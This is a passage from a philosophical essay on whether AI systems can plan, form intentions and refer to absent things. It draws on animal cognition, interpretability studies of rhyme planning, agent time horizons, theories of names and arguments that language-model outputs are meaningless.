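The birds might simply have stored food in the room they associated with hunger. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment that made this explanation less likely. This time both rooms provided breakfast, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. The birds tended to store in each room the food it would not provide.

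Others have doubted that the jays foresee anything. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected to a related claim, that jays anticipate what they will want later, arguing that the birds tested had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that Canada jays did not show the scrub-jays' preference for places without breakfast, and that some attempts to replicate work of this kind have failed.

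*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* compared foresight with a simpler explanation, that birds learn to store more of a food wherever it has been scarce. The two explanations predicted different patterns of storage, but in two experiments the jays followed neither pattern and spread their food fairly evenly, so the question remains open.

Even if scrub-jays do foresee the morning, they may not have plans in Bratman's sense. A bird that hides a peanut in the evening has finished preparing. The experiments don't show that it leaves details to fill in later, or that it sticks to a decision when a better option comes along. But they do suggest that an animal doesn't need language to use what it has learned to prepare for a situation it isn't in.

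### A robot that carried signals about its route

Edelman's group tried to give a machine the kind of memory that plans require. Their robot Darwin VII learned to categorize objects, but Edelman (2007) noted in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* that its memory "did not reflect sequences of events". So the group gave later devices a simulated hippocampus to see whether they could model long-term episodic memory.

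Jason Fleischer, Joseph Gally, Edelman and Krichmar reported on one of these devices, Darwin XI, in *Retrospective and Prospective Responses Arising in a Modeled Hippocampus* (2007). The robot moved through a plus-shaped maze, starting from different arms and heading for different goals. As it gained experience, units in its simulated hippocampus came to respond at particular places, as cells in a rat's hippocampus do. Some of these units also responded differently at the same place depending on where the robot had come from or where it was about to go.

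The simulated hippocampus came close to the kind of memory required in premise 5, since it related the robot's present position to its recent past and its next move. It ran on computers, so it counts against the claim in premise 7 that a computer can't have this kind of memory.

Darwin XI offers weaker evidence of planning. If a robot has learned always to turn left after coming from the north, a signal in its controller may predict the left turn even though the robot has never decided on anything. To conclude that it has a plan, we would want to see it keep to its goal when something blocks the usual route, and ignore things it would otherwise have pursued. Krichmar later described the group's hippocampal models as brittle because they could not transfer what they had learned from one task to another, whereas a person who can plan a flight can usually plan a train journey too.

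### A rhyme chosen in advance

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that a language model can prepare for words beyond the next one, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The rhyme alone doesn't show that the model planned ahead, because it could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

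The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature instead, the line ended in "green". In 25 poems where they inserted a word's feature this way, the line ended with that word about 70% of the time.

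The intervention matters because a feature can be active without affecting the output. Here, changing the feature altered both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model sometimes writes without planning the ending.

Other models plan ahead less. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) applied a stricter causal test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. Gemma completed the same rhyming task without selecting a rhyme in advance. When it wrote short programs, it planned for a later token in some cases but not in others, even on similar problems.

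In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models of several sizes. They used cases in which a later word affects an earlier one, such as the choice of "an" rather than "a" before "accountant". The larger models were better at choosing the earlier word, and the researchers traced the choice to features for the coming word. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Together these studies suggest that language models can prepare for later words, and that this ability grows with size but is far from universal.

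The "rabbit" feature resembles a small plan. It is partial, since it fixes the end of the line but leaves the middle open, and it guides the words before the ending. The researchers did not test whether it is stable. They could test this by changing a word in the middle of the line so that "habit" became the easier ending, then checking whether the model still worked toward "rabbit".

The feature also depends on memory in an unusual way. The text up to the line break determines the model's internal state at that point, so if the computer lost this state, it could recalculate it from the same text. The traveler can't recover a forgotten decision this way. By Sunday she has new information and different moods, and she might decide differently if she deliberated again.

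### What long tasks show

Rhymes involve looking ahead by a few words, but agents now complete much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

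Doing more than three days' work doesn't show that a system has intentions. That figure is how long the task would take a person, and a model may finish it much sooner. Long work also doesn't always need a plan. Someone facing a sink full of dishes can wash whichever is on top until none are left, because she can see from the remaining dishes what to do next. Similarly, an agent repairing a program that fails forty tests can run the tests, fix the first failure and repeat. The job might take a person days, but the agent doesn't have to remember any decision about the later steps.

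Many long tasks require early choices that constrain later ones. If an agent picks a database on the first day, the code it writes afterwards has to work with that database. But the decision might be recorded only in the existing code, not as a separate commitment in the agent's notes or internal states. Researchers could test this by deleting the agent's notes halfway through. If it continued just as well from the code alone, the notes weren't working as a plan.

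Researchers could also offer the agent a slightly better database late in the project, and then give it a reason to think the original would lose data. An agent with plans in Bratman's sense should generally ignore the offer but reconsider its choice when it learns of the possible data loss. A high success rate doesn't show whether an agent behaves this way, although an agent that reopened every decision would probably struggle with long tasks.

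The characters in Smallville, the simulated town, come closer to Bratman's description because each one acts on its stored plan for the day and revises it in response to events. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such systems "full-fledged planning agents". That fairly describes how the stored plans function, provided the language model doesn't rewrite them at every opportunity. Some philosophers would still deny that the characters intend anything, however well their plans guide them.

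### Whether a planner has to think "I"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981) that an agent must be able to form intentions, that doing so requires a first-person perspective, and that machines lack one. She followed Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to endorse a thought such as "I shall go home", and that one must think of oneself in the first person in that thought, not just by a name or description.

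Baker explained the difference with a story about a millionaire, J. Johnson. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he forgets who he is and works on a sheep farm. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can hold either belief without the other, "I am wealthy" doesn't mean the same to him as "J. Johnson is wealthy".

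According to Baker, a computer's "I" is only another name for the computer. A person who complains of heartburn may be wrong about the heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose it is. But a computer could answer every question about "I" with facts about a different computer. Baker also argued that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me." Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer.

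Suppose that before the kidnapping Johnson had written in his diary that he would fly to London on the tenth. When he reads the diary on the farm, he learns what J. Johnson was going to do, but this gives him no reason to pack. A stored decision works as a plan only for someone who takes it to be his own. An AI agent may make the opposite mistake. If its harness loads another agent's notes as though they were its own, it will probably act on them.

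The same kind of case casts doubt on Baker's claim that we never need the first-person form to describe a computer's states. An agent called Agent 7 might read in a shared log that Agent 7 must stop editing a file. It will stop only if it has the information that it is Agent 7. Its behavior therefore depends on the difference between "Agent 7 must stop" and "I must stop", much as Johnson's would, although this doesn't make the agent self-conscious.

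The Oedipus argument also has a gap. People can't deduce a first-person perspective from other facts either, so theirs must have another source. Baker hasn't shown that engineers couldn't build that source or that training couldn't produce it. A robot's battery sensor, for instance, is wired to that robot's own battery, so the robot doesn't have to work out whose battery is low.

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies that Baker sets too high a standard for intentions and underestimates what programs can do. He suggests that her idea of a program fits a toy car that follows a route someone has notched into a plastic disk. Real machines can take in information that no programmer supplied. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes around obstacles.

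Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which a person boards a plane with the intention of reaching London, England, if she favors going there, believes that boarding will take her there, and these attitudes cause her to board in the right way. If the plane is bound for London, Ontario, and a hijacker diverts it to England, she reaches her destination only by accident. Her belief has to be about herself, but she doesn't have to think of herself as "I", since a caveman fleeing a saber-toothed tiger might be caught if he stopped to think "I shall climb this tree".

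Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which she attributed to infants and dogs, from a robust one that she thought only persons have. A dog that wants its bone digs where it buried the bone, and it reasons from its own position without any concept of itself.

Berkich's reply works better for climbing trees than for planning flights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to see that his original account could not easily explain intentions for the future, which a person may have before taking any steps to carry them out. A plan for Sunday has to last until Sunday and still count as the planner's own then.

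Baker's example of a dog suggests that this may not require much. The dog acts on something it did earlier, and its memory is already organized around its own body and surroundings. A robot could retain a goal in the same way. Thoughts such as "I am the one who promised" may still require a robust perspective. Berkich acknowledges that his case also needs an argument that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

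### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they can't commit themselves to anything. In his view, commitment requires both intentionality that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation and the capacity to take an action as one's own. A model calculates probabilities for the next token and draws one at random, and he argues that nothing in this process amounts to endorsing the result.

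Suppose a model has to write either "cab" or "bus", and its network gives them scores of 2 and 1. The usual formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(cab) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

T is a setting called temperature. The model writes "cab" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As T approaches 0, that share approaches 100%.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't authorship, but a random step doesn't prevent commitment. The traveler could toss a coin to choose between the cab and the bus, then make the result part of her plan by sticking to it. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the model always take the most probable token. Keshet doesn't think this would produce commitment, so despite his title, his argument depends mainly on the absence of endorsement rather than on sampling.

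He also writes that models don't sample during training and the training objective captures regularities of language, not truth. This describes the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning the model does sample answers. When the score depends on whether a program runs correctly or an answer is right, training rewards more than resemblance to human text. That weakens one of his reasons for denying that models understand, but it doesn't show that they endorse what they write.

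In his most telling example, a model says in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them. He says it cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as authoritative. Lack of memory may partly explain this, since separate conversations usually share no text. H.M. could not have remembered a promise for an hour either, but he could presumably have meant it when he made it. A fairer test would put both statements in the same context window, ask the model to resolve the conflict, and check whether it kept to its answer through a long task when abandoning it became convenient.

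Keshet could accept a good result on this test and still deny that the model had committed itself, because its words mean nothing to it. But his argument would then presuppose that the model lacks original intentionality, so it couldn't be independent evidence for that conclusion. He supports the assumption with Searle's argument about symbols and the claim that training on text alone connects words only to other words. He extends this claim to models that also take in images and sound, because they often make little use of those inputs and rely on text.

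## How words and thoughts refer to particular things

Keshet claims that training on text connects words only to other words. This bears directly on the argument's sixth premise, that referring to an absent thing requires a memory linking the word or thought to it. Edelman did not explain this link, but philosophers of language have debated it for more than a century.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of a language model writing that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931. But it can be false about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician who died in 1932, only if the word "Peano" refers to him. The model has never met Peano, so if the word refers to him, something else must connect the word to him.

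### One thing and not its double

Suppose a woman talks to a stranger on a train and remembers him as a tall man with red hair. She doesn't know that he has an identical twin, whom her memory fits equally well. If the stranger later goes gray and his twin doesn't, her memory will fit the twin better. Yet when she wonders how the man from the train is doing, she is thinking about the man she met, not his twin.

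Cases like this are a problem for the description theory of names, which Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held in different versions around 1900. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes the version that the philosopher Saul Kripke attacked. In this version, competent speakers associate a name with a description, and the name refers to whoever alone fits that description, or fits it best. Searle replaced the single description with a bundle of descriptions, so that the name refers to whoever fits most of them.

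Suppose the model associates four claims with "Peano": he was Italian, he taught in Turin, he published axioms for arithmetic, and he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If the claims count equally, Peano satisfies three of them and Gödel one, so the name refers to Peano and the model's sentence about the incompleteness proof is false. But if that sentence were the only text about Peano in a model's training data, Gödel would fit the model's whole description, so the name would refer to Gödel and the sentence would be true.

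That can't be right, because the same thing could happen to a person. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, a logic student who has read a one-sentence article making the false claim about Peano. When he texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Kripke gave a real example, in which many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found earlier. If the description theory is correct, those people have been talking about Dedekind when they use Peano's name.

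Defenders of the theory can reply that Luke also believes Peano is the person other people call "Peano", and Peano fits that description. But this description helps only if other people's use of the name already refers to somebody, and it can't explain why their use does.

Putnam made a related point about words for substances by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If Twin Earth's libraries held the same strings of letters as ours, the same training procedure would produce a model with exactly the same weights. But the Twin Earth model's "Peano" would refer, if it referred to anyone, to a man on Twin Earth. Luke's brain,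 like the models' weights, would contain nothing that distinguishes the two mathematicians.

### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

Kripke proposed instead that names reach us through other people. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on. Someone far along this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if she can't tell him apart from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann or remember where she heard his name.

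In Kripke's account, someone first has to fix a name's reference, either by pointing to its bearer or by giving a description that the bearer satisfies. Anyone who later learns the name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as that speaker. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain of reference.

On this account, referring to an absent person by name takes very little memory. The speaker must remember the name but not how she learned it, and most of the link to its bearer lies in other people's past use. Premise 6 is therefore too strong as a claim about names. The premise is more plausible for the woman on the train, who never learned the stranger's name and has only her own memory to connect her to him.

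Gareth Evans thought that Kripke had chosen the wrong causal link. Europeans took the name "Madagascar" from reports in which it applied to part of the African mainland. They intended to use it as their informants did but applied it to the island, which it now names. Evans proposed that a name refers to the "dominant causal source" (quoted in Koch) of the information speakers associate with it. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island.

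Evans's theory still gives descriptions a role, but reference depends on where the information came from rather than whom it fits. The theory gives the right answer about the twins because the woman's memory retains information from the man she met. It also explains how the amnesic man who introduced his wife as his fiancée could have the right woman in mind, since his outdated information had come from her. Evans later added that a thinker must be able to distinguish the object from all others, which the woman on the train can do by thinking of the stranger as the man she met there.

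To apply the theory to language models, Koch uses "information" in the ordinary sense, in which a notebook can hold information. A model's weights hold data about the words that surround "Peano", and most of those data trace back to Peano through his papers, his students and his biographers. The model that has seen only the false sentence is a harder case. If the writer of that sentence had confused Peano with Gödel, Gödel may be the dominant source of the little information this model has.

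### Putnam's ant and Davidson's Swampman

Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Few people would claim that the ant had represented Churchill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* uses this example to explain Putnam's "causal constraint", the principle that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.

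The ant's trail has no causal link to Churchill, and the ant doesn't intend to draw anyone. We can't tell from the story which of these a language model would need in order to refer, so both sides of the current dispute can use it. Both imagine ants that happen to trace an English sentence, but one side says the sentence doesn't refer because the causal history is missing, and the other says it's because the intention is missing. A language model does have the causal history. If Peano's family name had been Rossi, people would have written "Rossi" and so would the model, whereas the ant would have left the same trail if Churchill had never lived.

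Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is a replica of Davidson that lacks only his history. Lightning destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denies that it can recognize his friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place" (quoted in Millikan 2014, *On Swampkinds*). He doesn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

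Swampman's synapses are exactly like Davidson's, so he is just as ready to smile at Davidson's friends. If memory is a changed readiness to sort and respond, as Edelman held, Swampman seems to have Davidson's memory, except that nothing changed his readiness. If Davidson is right, the readiness alone doesn't connect Swampman to any particular friend, because none of them helped to produce it. This supports premise 6 if "memory" means a state that the remembered thing helped to cause. It doesn't favor brains over computers, since the thing recorded can also help to cause a computer's record.

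Many philosophers find Davidson's verdict too sweeping. A functionalist will reply that Swampman's states play the same causal role as Davidson's, so they are beliefs as well. A middle position is that Swampman can't think of Davidson's oldest friend, whom he has never met, but can look at the tree in front of him and think that it is wet. This view seems the most plausible, and it implies that thoughts about particular absent things need a history even if some other thoughts don't.

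*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* argues that the thought experiment fails because it ignores its own conditions, especially that Swampman comes into being suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. A replica standing in another spot would see a different scene, but that would not give him any past contact with Davidson's friends, so the problem about reference remains.

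Davidson himself thought that an accidentally or artificially created thing could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, applies the story to machines. Suppose an accident produced a duplicate of a language model that nobody had trained on human writing. Wheeler holds that its sentences would not be true or false. An ordinary backup is different, because engineers copied its weights from the trained model and so preserved the causal link to the texts. The theories of names give the following answers about who "Peano" refers to:

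| Theory | Model trained on a whole library | Model that has seen only the false sentence | Accidental duplicate of the library model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Peano | Gödel | Peano, if its other words have meanings |
| Kripke's chain | Peano, if training can pass on a name | Peano, on the same condition | Nobody |
| Evans's source | Peano | Perhaps Gödel | Nobody |

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

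Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would answer "nobody" in every case. They argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had the right communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no meaning.

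Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally interpret her as saying something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant even though nobody interpreted her that way.

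They then generalize from ambiguous words to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to settle which one a speaker is using. A Canadian uses "boot" for footwear, while a British speaker may use it for a car's trunk. In their view, a community's conventions limit what a speaker can mean, but her intentions determine which conventions apply.

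Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the attitudes can be implicit, so the requirement doesn't exclude small children, who talk without thinking about conventions. Implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things in the world and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a connection between such a representation and behavior. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she has the intention she needs.

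Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how a language model processes text. Its tokens often don't match units of meaning, and it represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. They write that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or to the equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from protein data or brain scans, so they doubt that the network can encode the fact that its vectors stand for words. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls facts about trains, whereas the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

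The claim that a model has just one vector for each word is true only of the model's first step. Each later layer adds information from the surrounding text, so the internal state for "bat" differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has just one vector for "Muhammad", a name millions of people share, and so might refer to a famous boxer when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. But the model's later states for the name also depend on whose account the conversation is about.

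In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) reply to the point about tokens. A photocopier responds to ink rather than words, but it reliably produces words when given them, and its copies are meaningful. The small units a machine works with therefore don't rule out meaningful results.

None of this proves that a model has intentions. But the definition of an implicit intention is loose enough that the "rabbit" feature Anthropic found might meet it, since this internal state led the model to end a line with that word. It is unclear whether the feature stands for rabbits or only for the word "rabbit". The second premise depends on the answer, which we can't get from facts about tokens.

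The first premise is also open to doubt. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that an official's "I now pronounce you" gets its meaning from his role and an established practice, not from his private psychology. He adds that a passerby can learn about the weather from a note saying "It's raining" even if somebody scribbled it absentmindedly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the writer still had implicit attitudes toward the words. Even so, the bat case shows only that a speaker's intentions determine which of a word's existing English meanings applies. In a conversation about the history of logic, "Peano" has one obvious bearer, so there may be no choice left to make.

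Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the text seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning. We read it as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call "ersatz" meaning. This can be useful, and people can learn from it. But their view has the odd consequence that the model's sentence about Peano is not false, because the model has made no claim. A student who repeated the sentence in an essay would be making a false claim.

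### Belonging to a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to a different argument for the same conclusion. The argument is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. They accept that form alone doesn't determine reference, but reply that the strings have histories, which connect "Peano" to Peano whether or not the model has access to them. Luke has no access to the history of the name either.

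Mandelkern and Linzen argue that what matters is whether the model belongs to a speech community that uses the name for Peano. Membership can make up for a great deal of ignorance. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, partly because she uses "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models look much more like Luke than like ants, since the models take part in conversations in fairly normal ways, but they don't claim to have proved that models belong to the speech community.

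Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether membership in a linguistic community requires intentions. A speaker can't be required to intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because then Luke, whose beliefs fit Gödel, would be referring to Gödel, and he isn't. More plausibly, she must intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as her community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have that intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

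Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this general intention isn't enough, because it doesn't determine which of the two meanings of "bat" is meant. They also point out that Kripke required an intention to keep a name's reference. Without that intention, the externalist view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head doesn't distinguish someone who passes on "Napoleon" from someone who gives the name to an aardvark.

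Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brain. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano, although he is as isolated from the world as a model that has only read text. The case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But it doesn't show that a system can refer without intentions, because Izzy is human and clearly wants to get out.

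Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist position that meaning depends on what is inside a speaker's mind. Some internalists say that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, which a model could plausibly learn from text. This account works better for "and" than for "Peano", because on Twin Earth "Peano" would play the same role in everyone's reasoning but name a different man.

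### What could take the place of an intention

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states at all. For Koch, the purpose of Kripke's intention is to rule out cases like the aardvark, in which someone takes over a name and uses it for something else. Koch thinks that people need this intention only when they first pick up a name. After that they use it automatically, and the name keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently, which a model without intentions can't do.

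A model first picks up the name in training. Koch argues that this requires only a mechanism that keeps later use of the name continuous with earlier use. In people, the mechanism is an intention to use the name for whoever others use it for, while in a model it is the design of the training, which makes the model use words as the writers of its training texts did. Those writers belong to a chain that leads back to Peano, so the model's "Peano" refers to him too. Koch extends the argument to words for kinds of thing, such as "gold" and "tiger", which people also introduce with examples and then pass on.

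In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models represent words as vectors, which people don't appear to do, and that a model can't see a red beach ball and describe it. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim is about what designers built models to do, whatever the mechanism. He adds that speakers can use a name without being able to recognize its bearer.

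Green draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that respects their grammar. Someone who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" as a sentence with a noun and a verb, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. Green concludes that language models' words keep their usual meanings because the models have mastered grammar. Koch objects that Austin also required speakers to utter the words as belonging to a language, which takes an intention, so a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go". This is a fair reading of Austin, but Koch has already replaced the intention Kripke required with a feature of a model's design, and it isn't clear why Green couldn't do the same with the intention Austin required.

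Wheeler rejects the chain itself. He argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Whether Kant meant anything by his sentences would make no difference to someone counting the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books. In Wheeler's view, a model uses posts in much the same way, so it doesn't inherit their reference.

The analogy is weak because a count of "and" preserves almost nothing of what Kant wrote, while training preserves much of what people have written about Peano. Wheeler himself says that a model has implicitly absorbed "a conception of the world". He also relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is less trustworthy than technical evidence.

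Wheeler thinks that the names a language model produces refer to particular things, because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. He shares an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although no employee was thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers are enough for the name to refer. Similarly, a thermostat's display can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature.

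Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for such explanations. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to calculate how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. Wheeler could accept this, since a crack in a rock that looks like the number 70 doesn't show the temperature. But both models learned "Peano" from texts by the same writers, which suggests that the word's meaning depends more on those texts, and less on the designers, than he thinks.

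The original argument could still hold even if Koch or Wheeler is right. Koch says explicitly that he is asking whether the model's words refer, not whether the model does. Peano's name in a photocopy of his biography refers to him, although the photocopier has no thoughts. The original argument's conclusion already allows computers to refer in this derived sense.

### A name that nobody has used before

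Lederman and Mahowald test how far the comparison with a photocopier can go by imagining a program that picks single words at random from human texts and copies them out. Its copy of "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would deny that this was a meaningful sentence, because only chance had put the words in that order.

A program could take the Shakespeare sentence and replace the name, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has thought of it, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models likewise preserve the intelligibility of human writing. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. A new sentence about Peano can therefore get its meaning from human writing, even though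 nobody wrote that sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models are sensitive only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts matched those of ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights. But for the texts to stay the same while the words changed meaning, either the world they describe would have to change too, or most of what people wrote would have to be false. If the world changes too, this is a version of Twin Earth, where Luke's brain would also be the same. The test therefore counts against people as well, unless their ability to look at things sets them apart from models.

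Lederman and Mahowald then present a harder problem for the photocopier view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, yet presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so its reference can't come from earlier uses. They also proposed asking a model to draw a new picture in typed characters and name its parts, so that the things named would be new as well.

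Lederman and Mahowald consider several ways that human attitudes might still supply the reference. People who rated the model's answers in training might have supplied it, but models without that training seem able to do much the same. The user might have intended the new name to refer to somebody, but if a random process had produced the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They regard the reader as the most promising source, but if readers supply the reference, it is hard to explain how a model's sentence differs from identical marks made by the wind in sand.

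Lederman and Mahowald argue for the simpler explanation, that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson held in different forms, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks this theory might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions.

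The new name by itself is weak evidence, because much simpler programs also produce new names that refer. Software that hides patients' identities can replace each name in a medical file with an invented one. The invented name refers to the patient in that file, although nobody chose it and the software has no intentions. Plotting software can also label a curve it has just drawn. The model's ability to use the name afterwards is better evidence. If it can answer unexpected questions about Marion Starlight, keep the clues consistent and avoid giving the answer away, attributing an intention to it explains much of what it does. Someone who rejects interpretationism can still call that intention a useful fiction.

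### Looking, acting and returning

A model that has only read about the world can't name anything by pointing to it, as Koch acknowledges, but a robot with a camera can. Suppose a robot sees a blue mug on Anna's desk, stores an image of it and labels the record "Mug 7". The mug itself helped to cause the record, so on Evans's view the record is about that mug, even though no human text connected the label to it.

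While the robot is away, a cleaner takes the mug to the kitchen and leaves an identical one on the desk. The robot returns, compares the new mug with its image and records that Mug 7 is still there. This is a mistake only because the robot's record of Mug 7 came from the first mug. If "Mug 7" merely meant "the blue mug that looks like this", the new mug would fit just as well and the robot would be right.

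A robot that can act may also discover its mistake. It could go into the kitchen, find the other mug and use a scratch on the handle to work out which one it saw first. If it never discovers the mistake and keeps collecting information from the new mug for months, Evans's theory implies that the label will come to refer to the new mug, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island.

An agent without a body can do some of this with a computer file. It can open the file, save its location in notes, return the next day and find that someone has replaced it. Neither the agent nor anyone else can do this with Peano, who is dead. But with a search tool, the agent can consult a history of logic and correct its claim about who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

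Other people can also correct the robot. Wheeler cites Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which meaning arises when a speaker and an interpreter respond to each other and to a world they can both point to. A text-only model lacks that shared access, but Anna can hold up the mug on her desk and tell the robot that it isn't hers.

Searle would object that a camera only gives the program more symbols. A causal link is not enough, because a security camera's footage also comes from one mug and not an identical one, and nobody thinks the camera has that mug in mind. Unlike the security camera, the robot can use its record to find the same mug again, and can correct the record when it turns out to have followed the wrong one.

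## The Chinese room and the functionalist replies

A robot might learn from value signals which blocks to collect, remember where it saw them, plan a route and use a name for each one. Someone could still object that its states are about blocks only because its makers and users treat them that way. Searle's Chinese room argument is the best-known defense of this objection and the source of the eighth premise, that running a program does not by itself supply what a computer lacks.

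### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to a program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories, and that its program explains how people understand them.

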